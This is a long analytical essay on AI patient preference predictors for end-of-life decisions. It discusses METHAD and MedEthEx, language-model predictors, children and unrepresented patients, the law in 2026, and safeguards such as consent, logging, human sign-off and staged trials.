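| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

With 69 cases, the 75% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the figures for individual types are much less certain. The 75% should also be compared with the score of a program that always recommended treatment.

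For competent patients who refused very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood, METHAD's output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer. The error favoured treating these patients against their will. Meier and colleagues reduced it by adding more training cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor.

The cause was probably the same problem that rules out fixed weights in MedEthEx. Suppose, with invented weights and a single step, that a large benefit adds 3 and a fully competent refusal subtracts 2. The total of 1 gives an output of 0.73, which favours treatment. Increasing the weight on refusal to 5 lowers the output to 0.12. But a refusal by a patient rated two-thirds capable would then subtract about 3.3, giving an output of 0.42. He too could refuse a life-saving treatment, even if he had badly misunderstood it. METHAD's real network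 has more steps, but it can still only approximate a sharp dividing line by adding up weights.

For Dunne, the hospital would have to enter either Carol's or Martin's account of their father's wishes, or declare his wishes unknown. Leaving his wishes out would not avoid the problem, because judging the benefit of a tracheostomy depends on whether he would prefer a longer life or a more independent one, which is what his children disagree about.

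### What language models have added

MedEthEx and METHAD are now mostly of historical interest, and the Munich institute's project page, IEAI's *METHAD*, lists the work as finished. A language model like those Nolan and colleagues tested can work from a written description of the case and the patient's values, without a form or a set of scored examples.

Language models are much harder to inspect, however. Anyone can read MedEthEx's rule and reject it, whereas Chandak and colleagues had to infer from models' choices how much weight the models gave to similar principles. A better design might combine the two. A language model would suggest scores and quote the evidence for each, doctors would correct the scores, and a short published rule would turn them into advice. If the doctors disagreed with the advice, they could see whether they objected to a score or to the rule.

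Recent proposals also apply AI to requests for futile treatment, where METHAD did poorly and where a patient's wishes can conflict with a doctor's duty not to cause pointless suffering. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) explain that "futile" can mean at least two things: that treatment is very unlikely to work, or that the life it would preserve is not worth the treatment. AI could better estimate the chance that treatment will work, for example by showing that the chance of survival is 3% rather than 0.3%, but it cannot determine whether 3% is enough. Any cut-off is arbitrary, and someone who will otherwise certainly die may reasonably want to take a very small chance.

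Even the estimate can go wrong if a system learns from the results of its own advice. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with an illness would survive if treated. A system wrongly advises that treatment is futile for 60 of them, doctors stop treating those patients, and all 60 die. If the other 40 are treated and survive at the usual rate, 12 live. A new version trained on all 100 records would estimate survival at 12% and recommend stopping even more often. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would help, but the patients whose treatment continued were probably healthier at the start, so learning only from them would make treatment look too successful.

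### Is best interests a "safe harbour"?

Preference predictors might also be less controversial when used to help weigh benefits and harms. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that predictors could make best-interests decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster, even if one grants an implausibly strong version of the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information. They call this use a "safe harbour" in which developers could resolve the technical questions, because best-interests decisions are common in intensive care.

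The objection is much weaker here. Jane, the Catholic patient who thinks her age irrelevant, can object if a surrogate uses her age to predict what she would choose and calls the result her choice. But a doctor acting in her best interests does not claim to be making her choice, and already uses her age to judge how well a treatment is likely to work.

But a patient's interests may depend on her preferences, because there is often no medically superior option, as Earp and colleagues point out. The designers of a resuscitation assistant ran into this difficulty, according to a post on a BMJ blog. They asked whether it should predict the resuscitation order a patient had, the order the patient would have wanted, the order doctor and patient would agree on, whether doctors would actually attempt CPR, or what would be best for the patient. The model they worked out required asking patients how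 they felt about each possible outcome.

Suppose Dunne's doctors think the medical benefits and harms of a tracheostomy are evenly balanced. They will stop the ventilator if a predictor estimates that 70% of men like him would refuse, and continue it if the estimate is 30%. The prediction then determines the decision, whichever standard the doctors say they are using. Jane could make the same complaint about this decision, and so could the patient in Mainz's example who would not want a predictor used at all. The dispute over autonomy therefore disappears only where a different prediction would lead to the same decision.

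A prediction might also change which standard the doctors apply. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* discusses a woman whose family believe that treatment is not helping her and that her condition does not fit the person she was. Courts have put substituted judgment ahead of best interests when it is available, so her clinical team might feel bound by a prediction that contradicted the family. The team could then treat the prediction as her wish, even though it was meant to inform a judgement about her welfare.

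The least disputed use of AI here is to predict what treatment and life afterwards would be like, including pain, disability and how people in that condition rate their own lives. Researchers can check these predictions, as they did in the studies of patient-reported outcomes that Balch and colleagues reviewed. They can't check a final judgement of best interests in the same way. If a program agreed with doctors 90% of the time, that would show only that it judges much as they do, and the doctors might be wrong.

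Prince and colleagues would weigh a patient's predicted preferences alongside their future well-being. They think well-being matters most when the patient is predicted to want to limit life-sustaining treatment, because the patient might have adapted to a life they expected to hate. This is a good reason to look for evidence of adaptation, but not to raise the 80% threshold for stopping Dunne's ventilator, because that threshold already accounts for death being irreversible.

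### Children

A child has no earlier period of capacity to look back to. One of METHAD's examples is a ten-year-old with leukaemia whose parents want to stop chemotherapy because of its side effects. The treatment is highly effective and the prognosis very promising, so METHAD and the ethicists both favoured continuing.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* considers a harder case, based on a real one in Britain. Hannah is 12, and treatment for leukaemia has damaged her heart. Without a transplant she will probably die within months. She understands this, refuses the transplant and insists that she won't change her mind. A system could try to predict several things about her:

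| Prediction | Question |
|---|---|
| Resistance | Would she keep fighting the treatment if doctors went ahead? |
| Counterfactual choice | What would her adult self choose if she could come back and decide now? |
| Later endorsement | Would her adult self be glad of the decision? |

Her present wish is missing from the table because doctors can ask her. The last two questions can have different answers. An adult might be glad a reckless gamble paid off and still say she would not have taken it. Most evidence about adults' later views concerns whether they are glad, which does not show what they would have chosen.

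A prediction about Hannah's adult self cannot have the authority of Dunne's earlier wishes. When Dunne had capacity, he had a stake in his own future and could reasonably hope that others would follow his wishes, but Hannah's adult self does not exist yet. If she will exist only because doctors overrule the girl, it makes no sense for them to do so on the adult's authority. The paper therefore treats the adult's predicted views mainly as evidence of Hannah's best interests, because they suggest how well the treatment would fit the values she is likely to hold.

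These later views can be hard to use even as evidence, because the decision itself may shape them. Suppose 80% of teenagers who have a cosmetic operation are later glad they had it, and 80% of those who are refused one are later glad they didn't have it. Even if a system predicted both figures perfectly, its predictions would give no reason to prefer either option. With life-saving treatment, the evidence also comes only from survivors, as it does for adults in intensive care.

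Testing would also be slow, because researchers would have to wait 13 years to check a prediction of what 12-year-olds will think at 25. A related proposal, the digital life model, would adapt a simulation to a person's present values and use evidence from similar people to predict how that person's outlook might change. Its proponents suggest testing it first on smaller matters, such as reactions to exam results. Success there would be encouraging, but reacting to an exam result is very different from deciding about a transplant.

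There is no obvious standard for how accurate a predictor of a child's future wishes should be. For an adult, the predictor's accuracy can be compared with that of surrogates, who are also trying to predict the patient's wishes. Parents and doctors are trying to judge what is best for the child, so 80% accuracy in predicting her future wishes would not show that the predictor was better than they are.

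If Hannah has the capacity to decide, a prediction that she will change her mind may not justify overruling her. Doctors must respect an adult's refusal even when they are sure the adult will regret it. Some courts have nevertheless overruled adolescents who seemed to have capacity, and someone who gives less weight to an adolescent's autonomy could cite the prediction as a reason to overrule Hannah. Showing her the prediction and discussing it with her would be less controversial. The real Hannah was allowed to refuse, later changed her mind and had the transplant, and at 18 said she was glad. Forcing the operation on her might have hardened her opposition, so a prediction of only her final view would not have shown that this view might depend on how the doctors treated her.

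### Patients who never had capacity

Some people have never had capacity and never will, such as those with severe intellectual disabilities. To predict what they would choose with capacity, a system would have to copy the preferences of people without their disability, who may value different things. Researchers could never check the prediction, because no such patient could later say whether it was right. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* concludes that predicting preferences for these patients is probably inappropriate. Decisions should rest on the patient's best interests, which depend partly on what they like and want now.

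This seems right for predictions of an imaginary competent self, but it does not rule out predictions about the actual person. Suppose a man with a severe intellectual disability needs dialysis three times a week. Records of his earlier hospital visits might help staff predict whether the machine will frighten him, whether he will pull out the needles and whether having his sister beside him will help. They could check each prediction within days and adjust the treatment. His distress would count because of what it is like for him, and nobody would have to invent the choice he might have made with a different mind.

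### When ethicists disagree

A common objection to all these systems is that a machine should not settle cases that ethicists disagree about. If half of a group of ethicists would continue Dunne's ventilation and half would stop it, a program trained on either half would present a disputed opinion as the answer.

The Andersons accept much of this. MedEthEx can learn a rule only to the extent that ethicists agree, and Anderson and colleagues would have an adviser pass difficult decisions to its user. The Andersons repeat the point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where they recommend keeping humans involved when there is no agreement on the ethics. They would also blame a machine's unethical behaviour on the people who designed and built it.

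Their reply makes the systems safer but less useful. The physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study were divided on nearly half the cases. A program that gave advice only where doctors largely agreed would have given none on those cases, probably including many where doctors most wanted help. Withholding advice also has consequences, and Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that deciding not to act is itself a moral choice.

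The program could instead report the disagreement. METHAD's single number does this badly, because 0.5 could mean either that every ethicist found the case finely balanced or that they were firmly divided. The program would be more useful if it reported that six of ten ethicists would continue Dunne's treatment, and that the four who would stop it all believed that depending on others every day would be a serious harm to him. Carol and Martin could then discuss whether that is true, which they are better placed to judge than the ethicists.

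## What authority should the system have, and under what safeguards?

Walter Dunne's hospital must decide in advance how much weight to give a prediction about him, however good the prediction is. Carol and Martin could consider it along with everything else, or the hospital could follow it unless somebody intervenes.

### From discussion aid to decision-maker

According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler's 2014 proposal gave the patient preference predictor (PPP) three possible roles. It could aid discussion between doctors and surrogates. Its prediction could also serve as a weak default, which doctors follow unless a surrogate objects, or as a strong default, which they follow unless there is a "compelling reason" to think the prediction contradicts the patient's values.

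The people who tried ACPAgent in Singapore imagined a wider range of roles, which Sim and colleagues sort into four: an educational tool for rehearsing hard decisions, an elicitor that helps people work out their preferences, a proxy whose decisions need a human's approval, and a legal proxy that could uphold a patient's wishes against the family. The table arranges all these roles by authority, assuming the system predicts that Dunne would refuse the tracheostomy.

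| Role | Effect of the prediction | How people can depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Educational tool or elicitor | None, because Dunne would have used it while he was well | He corrects it himself |
| Discussion aid | His children and doctors weigh it with the other evidence | They decide otherwise |
| Proxy with human sign-off | Treatment stops if a named person approves | That person withholds approval |
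| Weak default | Treatment stops if his surrogate says nothing | The surrogate objects |
| Strong default | Treatment stops even if his surrogate objects | Somebody shows a compelling reason |
| Legal proxy or sole decision-maker | Treatment stops | Somebody goes to court |

A proxy with sign-off has less power than even a weak default, because its decision takes effect only if somebody approves it, whereas a default takes effect unless somebody objects. If Martin could not bring himself to speak, his father would stay on the ventilator under the sign-off rule, but treatment would end under the default. The same feature makes a default attractive, because it spares a surrogate from having to say "stop".

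ACPAgent's users disagreed about how much authority it should have. One woman would trust it over doctors, and sometimes over relatives who "want you to live no matter what". A man who had agreed with four of its five recommendations still thought a decision about life support was too painful for a machine to make. Sim and colleagues favour a role between tool and proxy, which they call an advocate. It would present the patient's values and earlier reasoning to the family and doctors, who would still decide. They leave open whether it should only repeat what the patient said or argue for it. Repetition is safer, because an advocate that argues must apply the patient's reasons to circumstances the patient never considered.

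Whether a default should be weak or strong depends partly on how good surrogates are at spotting wrong predictions. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *w* the share of its wrong predictions that surrogates overrule, and *r* the share of its right ones that they overrule. The share of correct outcomes is then

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

Suppose the system correctly predicts what 75 of 100 patients would want. If surrogates overrule 60% of its wrong predictions and 20% of its right ones, 60 patients keep the right treatment and 15 gain it. The total is still 75, so the objections change which patients get the wrong treatment but not how many. If surrogates must give reasons for overruling the system, and therefore overrule only 40% of the wrong predictions and 5% of the right ones, the total rises to about 81. But if the requirement intimidates them, so that they overrule only 10% of the wrong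 predictions and 5% of the right ones, the total falls to about 74. Nobody has measured these shares for families at a bedside, so hospitals have no basis yet for making the system's prediction a strong default.

### What patients and surrogates want

Refolo and colleagues report a survey, led by Wendler, that asked 1,169 people to imagine that a car accident had left them unable to make decisions. Most (78.9%) would want doctors to use a patient preference predictor (PPP), while 15.2% would not.

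In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Of these, 21 would support the use of a patient preference predictor (PPP) if it made surrogates more accurate, ten of them strongly. Wendler was one of the researchers, but the interviewer had no part in developing the PPP. Some participants valued it as evidence and others as a starting point for their own thinking. One woman thought that a tool built from other people's answers might reassure a surrogate that "you're not alone in this mess". Reasons for not supporting it included the views that surrogates should choose what is medically best and that algorithms can discriminate.

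Several supporters would recommend a PPP to others but not use it themselves, because they believed they already knew what the patient wanted. Howard and colleagues point out that surrogates are often wrong about this, even after decades with the patient, but that their confidence protects them from distress. An accurate predictor could therefore improve a patient's treatment but make the surrogate feel worse.

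Of the 26 surrogates, 24 said that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use a PPP. They reasoned that whoever is responsible for a decision should have the authority to choose how to make it. Howard and colleagues, however, cite research in which most patients preferred the method that best predicts their wishes over the one that is least stressful for their families. A patient might therefore want doctors to use a PPP even if the surrogate refuses to look at it.

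Howard and colleagues do not resolve this conflict, but suggest that advance directives could record how a patient wants others to decide, including whether to use a PPP. A patient whose chosen surrogate disagrees could then name somebody else. Earp and colleagues would use a P4 by default if the patient is known to have wanted it, and otherwise let the family say whether and how they want to engage with it. That seems right, because Carol's responsibility gives her a strong claim to reach her decision in her own way, but not to stop the doctors from seeing evidence that her father had asked them to consider.

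Dunne left no such instruction, and knowing that 79% of people want a predictor does not show that he would.

### The case against replacing surrogates

In a 2025 editorial, Truog and Morrison opposed replacing human surrogates with AI. The expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Should AI be used in end-of-life medical decisions?* (2025) thought it too strong to say that humans should "always" decide, but doubted that we would ever want to "give away our humanity" in decisions of such consequence. A Fox News opinion piece argues that patients appoint a surrogate to exercise judgement in circumstances nobody foresaw, not merely to recite their wishes.

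Surrogates need the freedom to use their judgement. If Dunne developed a second infection tomorrow, somebody would have to work out what his wishes implied for it. But that freedom also lets surrogates decide by what they would want for themselves, as they often seem to do. This supports keeping a person in charge and giving that person better evidence.

Earp and colleagues reply to their critics that they never proposed replacing human decision-makers. They want the P4 to be optional, with hospital policies that keep the family and the medical team responsible for the decision. One critic, Riddle, sees a dilemma because a predictor is useful for avoiding human errors, such as panic, but can avoid them only if doctors step aside. Earp and colleagues call this a false choice, since a predictor that works alongside people could lose some of its benefits and still be worth having.

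The reply describes the design accurately, but a rule that predictions are only advice does not make people treat them as advice. The editorial in Bioethics Today warns that a direct, numerical answer will attract people struggling with a painful choice. A hospital could check this by counting how often families and doctors depart from the predictions. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a surrogate is right 68% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two should disagree in about 39% of cases (0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.68). If families followed the system 99% of the time, most of them would have stopped forming their own view, despite the rule.

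### Patients with nobody to speak for them

An unrepresented patient is an incapacitated patient with neither an advance directive nor an available surrogate. The argument for giving a machine authority is strongest for these patients, because no relative's role needs protecting. If Dunne had no children and no close friends, the decision would fall to doctors, a committee or a court-appointed guardian, who would probably never have met him while he was well. Earp and colleagues argue that a P4 that was only as accurate as surrogates could still be a major improvement for such patients, because the decision might otherwise be made without any personal information about them. Many more people may become unrepresented as families shrink. Six of the 15 people who tried ACPAgent could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy.

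However, a relative does more than guess what the patient would want. Carol can tell the system about the nursing home, agree to the use of her father's records, and notice if the prediction is absurd. One of the surrogates whom Howard and colleagues interviewed asked how accurate the information going into the system would be if nobody close to the patient were there.

Earp and colleagues would at first allow a P4 only with explicit consent, from the patient or a proxy, for each type of data. If Dunne had no children, he would have no proxy to consent for him, and he would have given no consent himself. The system could not read his email and would have to rely on general facts about him, such as his age and illness. The patients who most need a personal prediction would therefore be the least likely to get one, unless somebody had asked their permission in advance.

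We also don't know how accurate a predictor would be for patients who have no surrogate, because studies that compare a system with surrogates leave them out. People who are homeless, estranged from their families or the last of their generation may want different things from people with a spouse at the bedside. Researchers could test a predictor's accuracy for this group by recruiting people who still have capacity but have nobody to name as a surrogate, and comparing its predictions with their answers.

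When a patient has no relatives, the lack of an alternative is a good reason to show the system's prediction to whoever decides, but not to let the system make the decision, because the patient also has nobody to catch a mistake. A better arrangement would give the prediction to an independent advocate, who would look for neighbours, old colleagues and a family doctor, and make the best case against the prediction. This check is most needed when the prediction favours stopping treatment, because continuing treatment or running a time-limited trial leaves time to find better evidence if the prediction is wrong.

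### The law in December 2026

A patient cannot appoint a program as a health care agent under the main statutes on health care powers of attorney. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who holds a lasting power of attorney for health to be an individual aged 18 or over. California's Probate Code defines a health care agent as an individual, and New York's Public Health Law defines one as an adult. Dunne could have instructed Carol in writing to consult a P4, but this would not have appointed the P4 as an agent.

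Under English law, unless the patient has appointed an attorney or a court has appointed a deputy, doctors decide in the patient's best interests. They must consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and consult the family where practicable. A prediction could be evidence of those wishes, which is a different role from the one its inventors had in mind. But the Act forbids anyone to judge best interests merely on the basis of a person's age, or of a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. A doctor who relied on a PPP given only Dunne's age and diagnosis would come close to breaking that rule.

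The law already provides for some unrepresented patients. In England and Wales, the health service must normally instruct an independent mental capacity advocate before serious medical treatment if there is nobody suitable to consult. Part of the advocate's job is to find out what the patient would probably have wanted, and a predictor could help with that. In New York, doctors acting without a surrogate can generally withdraw life-sustaining treatment only if the patient would die imminently even with it and continuing it would violate accepted medical standards. Otherwise they need a court's approval. A man with a one in three chance of getting home would not meet the first condition, even if a P4 predicted with high confidence that he would refuse treatment.

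In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When such a decision uses health data, the exceptions are narrow, and the main one is the person's explicit consent. This is a serious obstacle to letting an AI system decide alone for patients who never gave that consent.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities points in two directions. It gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to respect their "rights, will and preferences". The committee that monitors the treaty said in 2014 that when nobody can establish what a person wants, the best interpretation of their will and preferences should replace a judgement of their best interests. A P4 might help with that interpretation. But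 the committee also wants states to replace substitute decision-makers with support for the person's own decisions, and Article 12 calls for protection against conflicts of interest and undue influence, and for regular independent review. A system that helps a supporter interpret Dunne's wishes fits this much better than one that decides for him. (The United Kingdom and the European Union have ratified the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it.)

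It is less clear whether a predictor counts as a medical device. American law covers software intended for use in diagnosing or treating disease, and a developer could argue that a forecast of someone's wishes does neither. That argument would be weaker for a program that recommended stopping a ventilator. Even if the software meets that definition, a 2016 statute exempts some decision support from regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must advise health professionals and let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but it could not remove these statutory conditions. A system that advises Dunne's doctors by quoting his messages might meet them. A fine-tuned model that could not show where its answer came from probably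 would not, and neither would an app that advised Carol directly.

The EU's AI Act applies to such tools mainly through medical device law. If a predictor counts as a medical device, it falls in the highest risk class when doctors use its information for decisions that could cause death. It would then need an outside assessment, which makes it "high-risk" under the AI Act. Its developer would have to build in logging and human oversight, including the ability to disregard its output. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The 2024 Act set August 2027 as their start date, and the European Commission has since proposed a delay. If the predictor is not a device, the high-risk rules may not apply, because the Act's separate list of high-risk uses does not mention surrogate decisions.

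Liability for a wrong prediction would probably fall first on the people who acted on it. California protects health care providers who comply in good faith with the decision of a person they believe has authority to make it. Doctors who stopped Dunne's ventilator at Carol's request could rely on that protection. Doctors who simply followed a program's output would have to defend the decision as their own, because a program is not a person with such authority. A family could also sue the developer. A new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes defects easier to prove in technically complex cases.

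Proving that a prediction was wrong would be difficult in any country. A prediction that a patient is 70% likely to refuse treatment is not mistaken just because that patient would have accepted it. A claimant would need to show, for instance, that the developer had tested the model badly or that the hospital had used it on patients unlike those in the tests. Wrongly withholding treatment also carries a different legal risk from wrongly giving it. Courts are used to treating death as an injury, but American courts have often been reluctant to treat continued life as one, as Ohio's Supreme Court was in 1996. A developer worried about lawsuits would therefore have reason to build a system that favours treatment, without telling families.

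### Safeguards, in the order a hospital would need them

Consent comes first, because it is easiest to get years before anyone needs the system. A clinic could ask patients during a routine visit whether they would want a prediction, which records it could use and who could see the result. Opting out should be as easy as agreeing, and an opt-out should also cover predictors that use only age and diagnosis. Since nobody asked Dunne, his hospital should ask Carol and Martin whether he would have minded before it opens his email, and should not use the P4 if either gives a good reason to think he would have.

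Someone must look for an advance directive before anyone runs the system. A rule that directives take precedence achieves little if staff do not check for them, and many do not. The software could refuse to start until a named member of staff had recorded where they searched and whom they asked. If a signed refusal of long-term ventilation turned up in Dunne's desk, the doctors would rely on the document instead of the prediction. The same check should establish whether Dunne can answer for himself.

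The family should then give their own account before they see the result, so that the prediction does not shape what they remember. The result should come with its evidence. For Dunne, the screen might show a 70% chance that he would refuse, followed by the facts or passages that most affected the estimate and the figure the system would give for any man of his age with his illness. It should also show how well such estimates have matched the answers of similar patients, including those from his own background, and what information is missing from his records. If too much is missing, the system should give no estimate.

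A person must then sign the decision. That person should have the authority to refuse, enough time to read the evidence, and a duty to write down their own reasons, which should not include "the system predicted refusal". One of ACPAgent's users trusted the agent she had trained but still wanted a human witness, because the process was "so cold when it's just me and the bot". In Dunne's case, his lawful surrogate and his senior doctor should both sign, since the surrogate can explain his wishes and the doctor can explain the prognosis. At the family's 80% threshold, a 70% estimate means continuing treatment, perhaps as a time-limited trial.

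The hospital should log every run of the model, including those that staff discard. Each entry should record the model version, the records it was given, the wording of the question, the output and who saw it. Otherwise a doctor who disliked an answer could reword the question until they got one they liked, and file only that one. Sim and colleagues also recommend logging the reasons for major changes in an agent's advice.

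Martin would need the log to contest the result. He might say that the system had misread a joke, that it had never been tested on men like his father, or that Carol had misremembered. An ethics committee with no stake in the software could hear him within two or three days, and a court could hear the case if the dispute continued. Treatment should continue in the meantime, but the deadline matters because Dunne may be in pain and delay could prolong it. The right to contest a result would be useless to an unrepresented patient unless the hospital appointed somebody with the power to object.

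### Keeping money out of the prediction

Five of the surrogates in Howard and colleagues' study feared that a PPP might be used to deny expensive care. ACPAgent's users had similar doubts, and one said his trust would depend on "who's running the bot, who owns the bot". The worry is reasonable because supporters, including Earp and colleagues, count savings among the possible benefits. Everyone gains if a hospital saves money by not giving patients treatment they would have refused. But a hospital with a savings target saves just as much when the system wrongly predicts refusal, and saves nothing when it correctly predicts that a patient would want treatment.

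Cost could influence decisions even if nobody changes the model. Suppose that each year 200 of a hospital's patients have a predicted chance of refusing treatment between 65% and 80%, averaging 72%. If managers lowered the threshold for stopping treatment from 80% to 65%, it would end for all 200, about 56 of whom would have wanted it to continue. The model's accuracy and calibration would not change, so an audit of the software would find nothing wrong. The hospital should therefore publish any default threshold, let patients and families choose a different one, and record who made each change.

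Insurers should not see individual patients' predictions or make payment depend on following them. The developer's fee should not rise with the number of bed-days saved. Where hospitals earn more by treating more, they have a financial reason to continue treatment, so the contract should not reward extra treatment either. Howard and colleagues suggest an independent board to oversee how a PPP is developed and used. A board that included former patients and surrogates, and nobody responsible for the hospital's budget, could also compare how often treatment stops for patients with different kinds of insurance.

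### When should a model expire?

A personal model goes out of date as the person changes. One of ACPAgent's users said her confidence in it would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it. Another liked the idea of a "buddy" that would grow old with her, but worried about a system that kept learning, and preferred the stability of a signed document. A reasonable compromise is a model that does not change between reviews. Every few years, and after a serious diagnosis or a bereavement, the patient would review the model by answering new questions and checking whether it predicted the answers. If the patient missed a review, the hospital could still use the model as old evidence, clearly dated.

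The software can also change while the patient stays the same. If a developer replaced the underlying language model, the system's estimate of the chance that Dunne would refuse might rise from 70% to 85% and cross the family's threshold. Before any such replacement, the new version should have to reproduce Dunne's own answers at least as well as the old one did. Sim and colleagues add that the system should make clear which inputs can change its advice and who may supply them. Once Dunne has lost capacity, relatives can add evidence of what he used to want, but nobody can update his values for him.

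### From silent tests to families

No hospital appears to use a preference predictor in patients' care. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reported in October 2025 that none had reached clinical settings in the 18 years since the original proposal. It attributes this to designs that ignore how quickly staff must decide and who else is involved, and recommends starting from the needs of a particular ward, such as intensive care for severe brain injuries. At the University of Washington, Ahmad, who wrote the analysis of fairness in DNR recommendations, has been exploring a possible hospital system, but the university told the news site Ars Technica in October 2025 that no such system was in use in patient care.

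A careful trial would increase the system's influence only as the evidence allowed:

1. In silent testing, the system makes predictions for patients who still have capacity, and researchers compare these with the patients' own answers. It also runs in the background for incapacitated patients, but nobody treating them sees the output. This shows how often the records are too thin, how often it abstains, and whether its answer would have arrived in time.
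2. In rehearsals, doctors and ethics consultants use the system on past cases. The researchers plant some wrong predictions among the right ones and count how many the staff catch.
3. Families who agree then receive predictions as a discussion aid, with all the safeguards in place.
4. Researchers test a weak default only if surrogates in the third stage overruled wrong predictions much more often than right ones.

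The third stage needs three randomly assigned groups. The first would receive usual care, the second a structured conversation about the patient's values, and the third the same conversation plus a prediction of the patient's wishes. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether any benefit to families in the third came from the prediction or from the conversation.

Researchers should not assume that trying to help families is harmless. Howard and colleagues describe a study in which better communication and emotional support improved families' opinion of how staff communicated but did not reduce their distress. In another study, meetings led by palliative care specialists did not reduce anxiety or depression among the families of patients with long critical illnesses, and may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress. A predictor that contradicted a daughter who was confident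 she knew her parent's wishes could do similar harm.

Surrogates' distress six months later should therefore be a main outcome. If a third of surrogates suffer lasting distress under usual care, researchers would need about 1,500 surrogates, 500 in each of three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to a quarter, and more to allow for people who stop replying. They should also record how long decisions took, how often families overruled the system, how many contested a result, and how often treatment stopped in each group of patients. Survival alone would be a poor measure, because a system that helped people refuse unwanted treatment might lower it.

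The hardest outcome to measure is whether patients got what they wanted. Researchers must establish accuracy in the silent stage, with people who can still answer. They should not test it later by asking patients before major surgery about future treatment and sealing the answers until the surrogates of those who lost capacity have decided. A sealed answer that covered the decision at hand would be an expressed wish, which doctors would have to follow, and hiding it for the experiment would wrong the patient. Researchers must instead use the later stages to learn how predictions affect families and their decisions.
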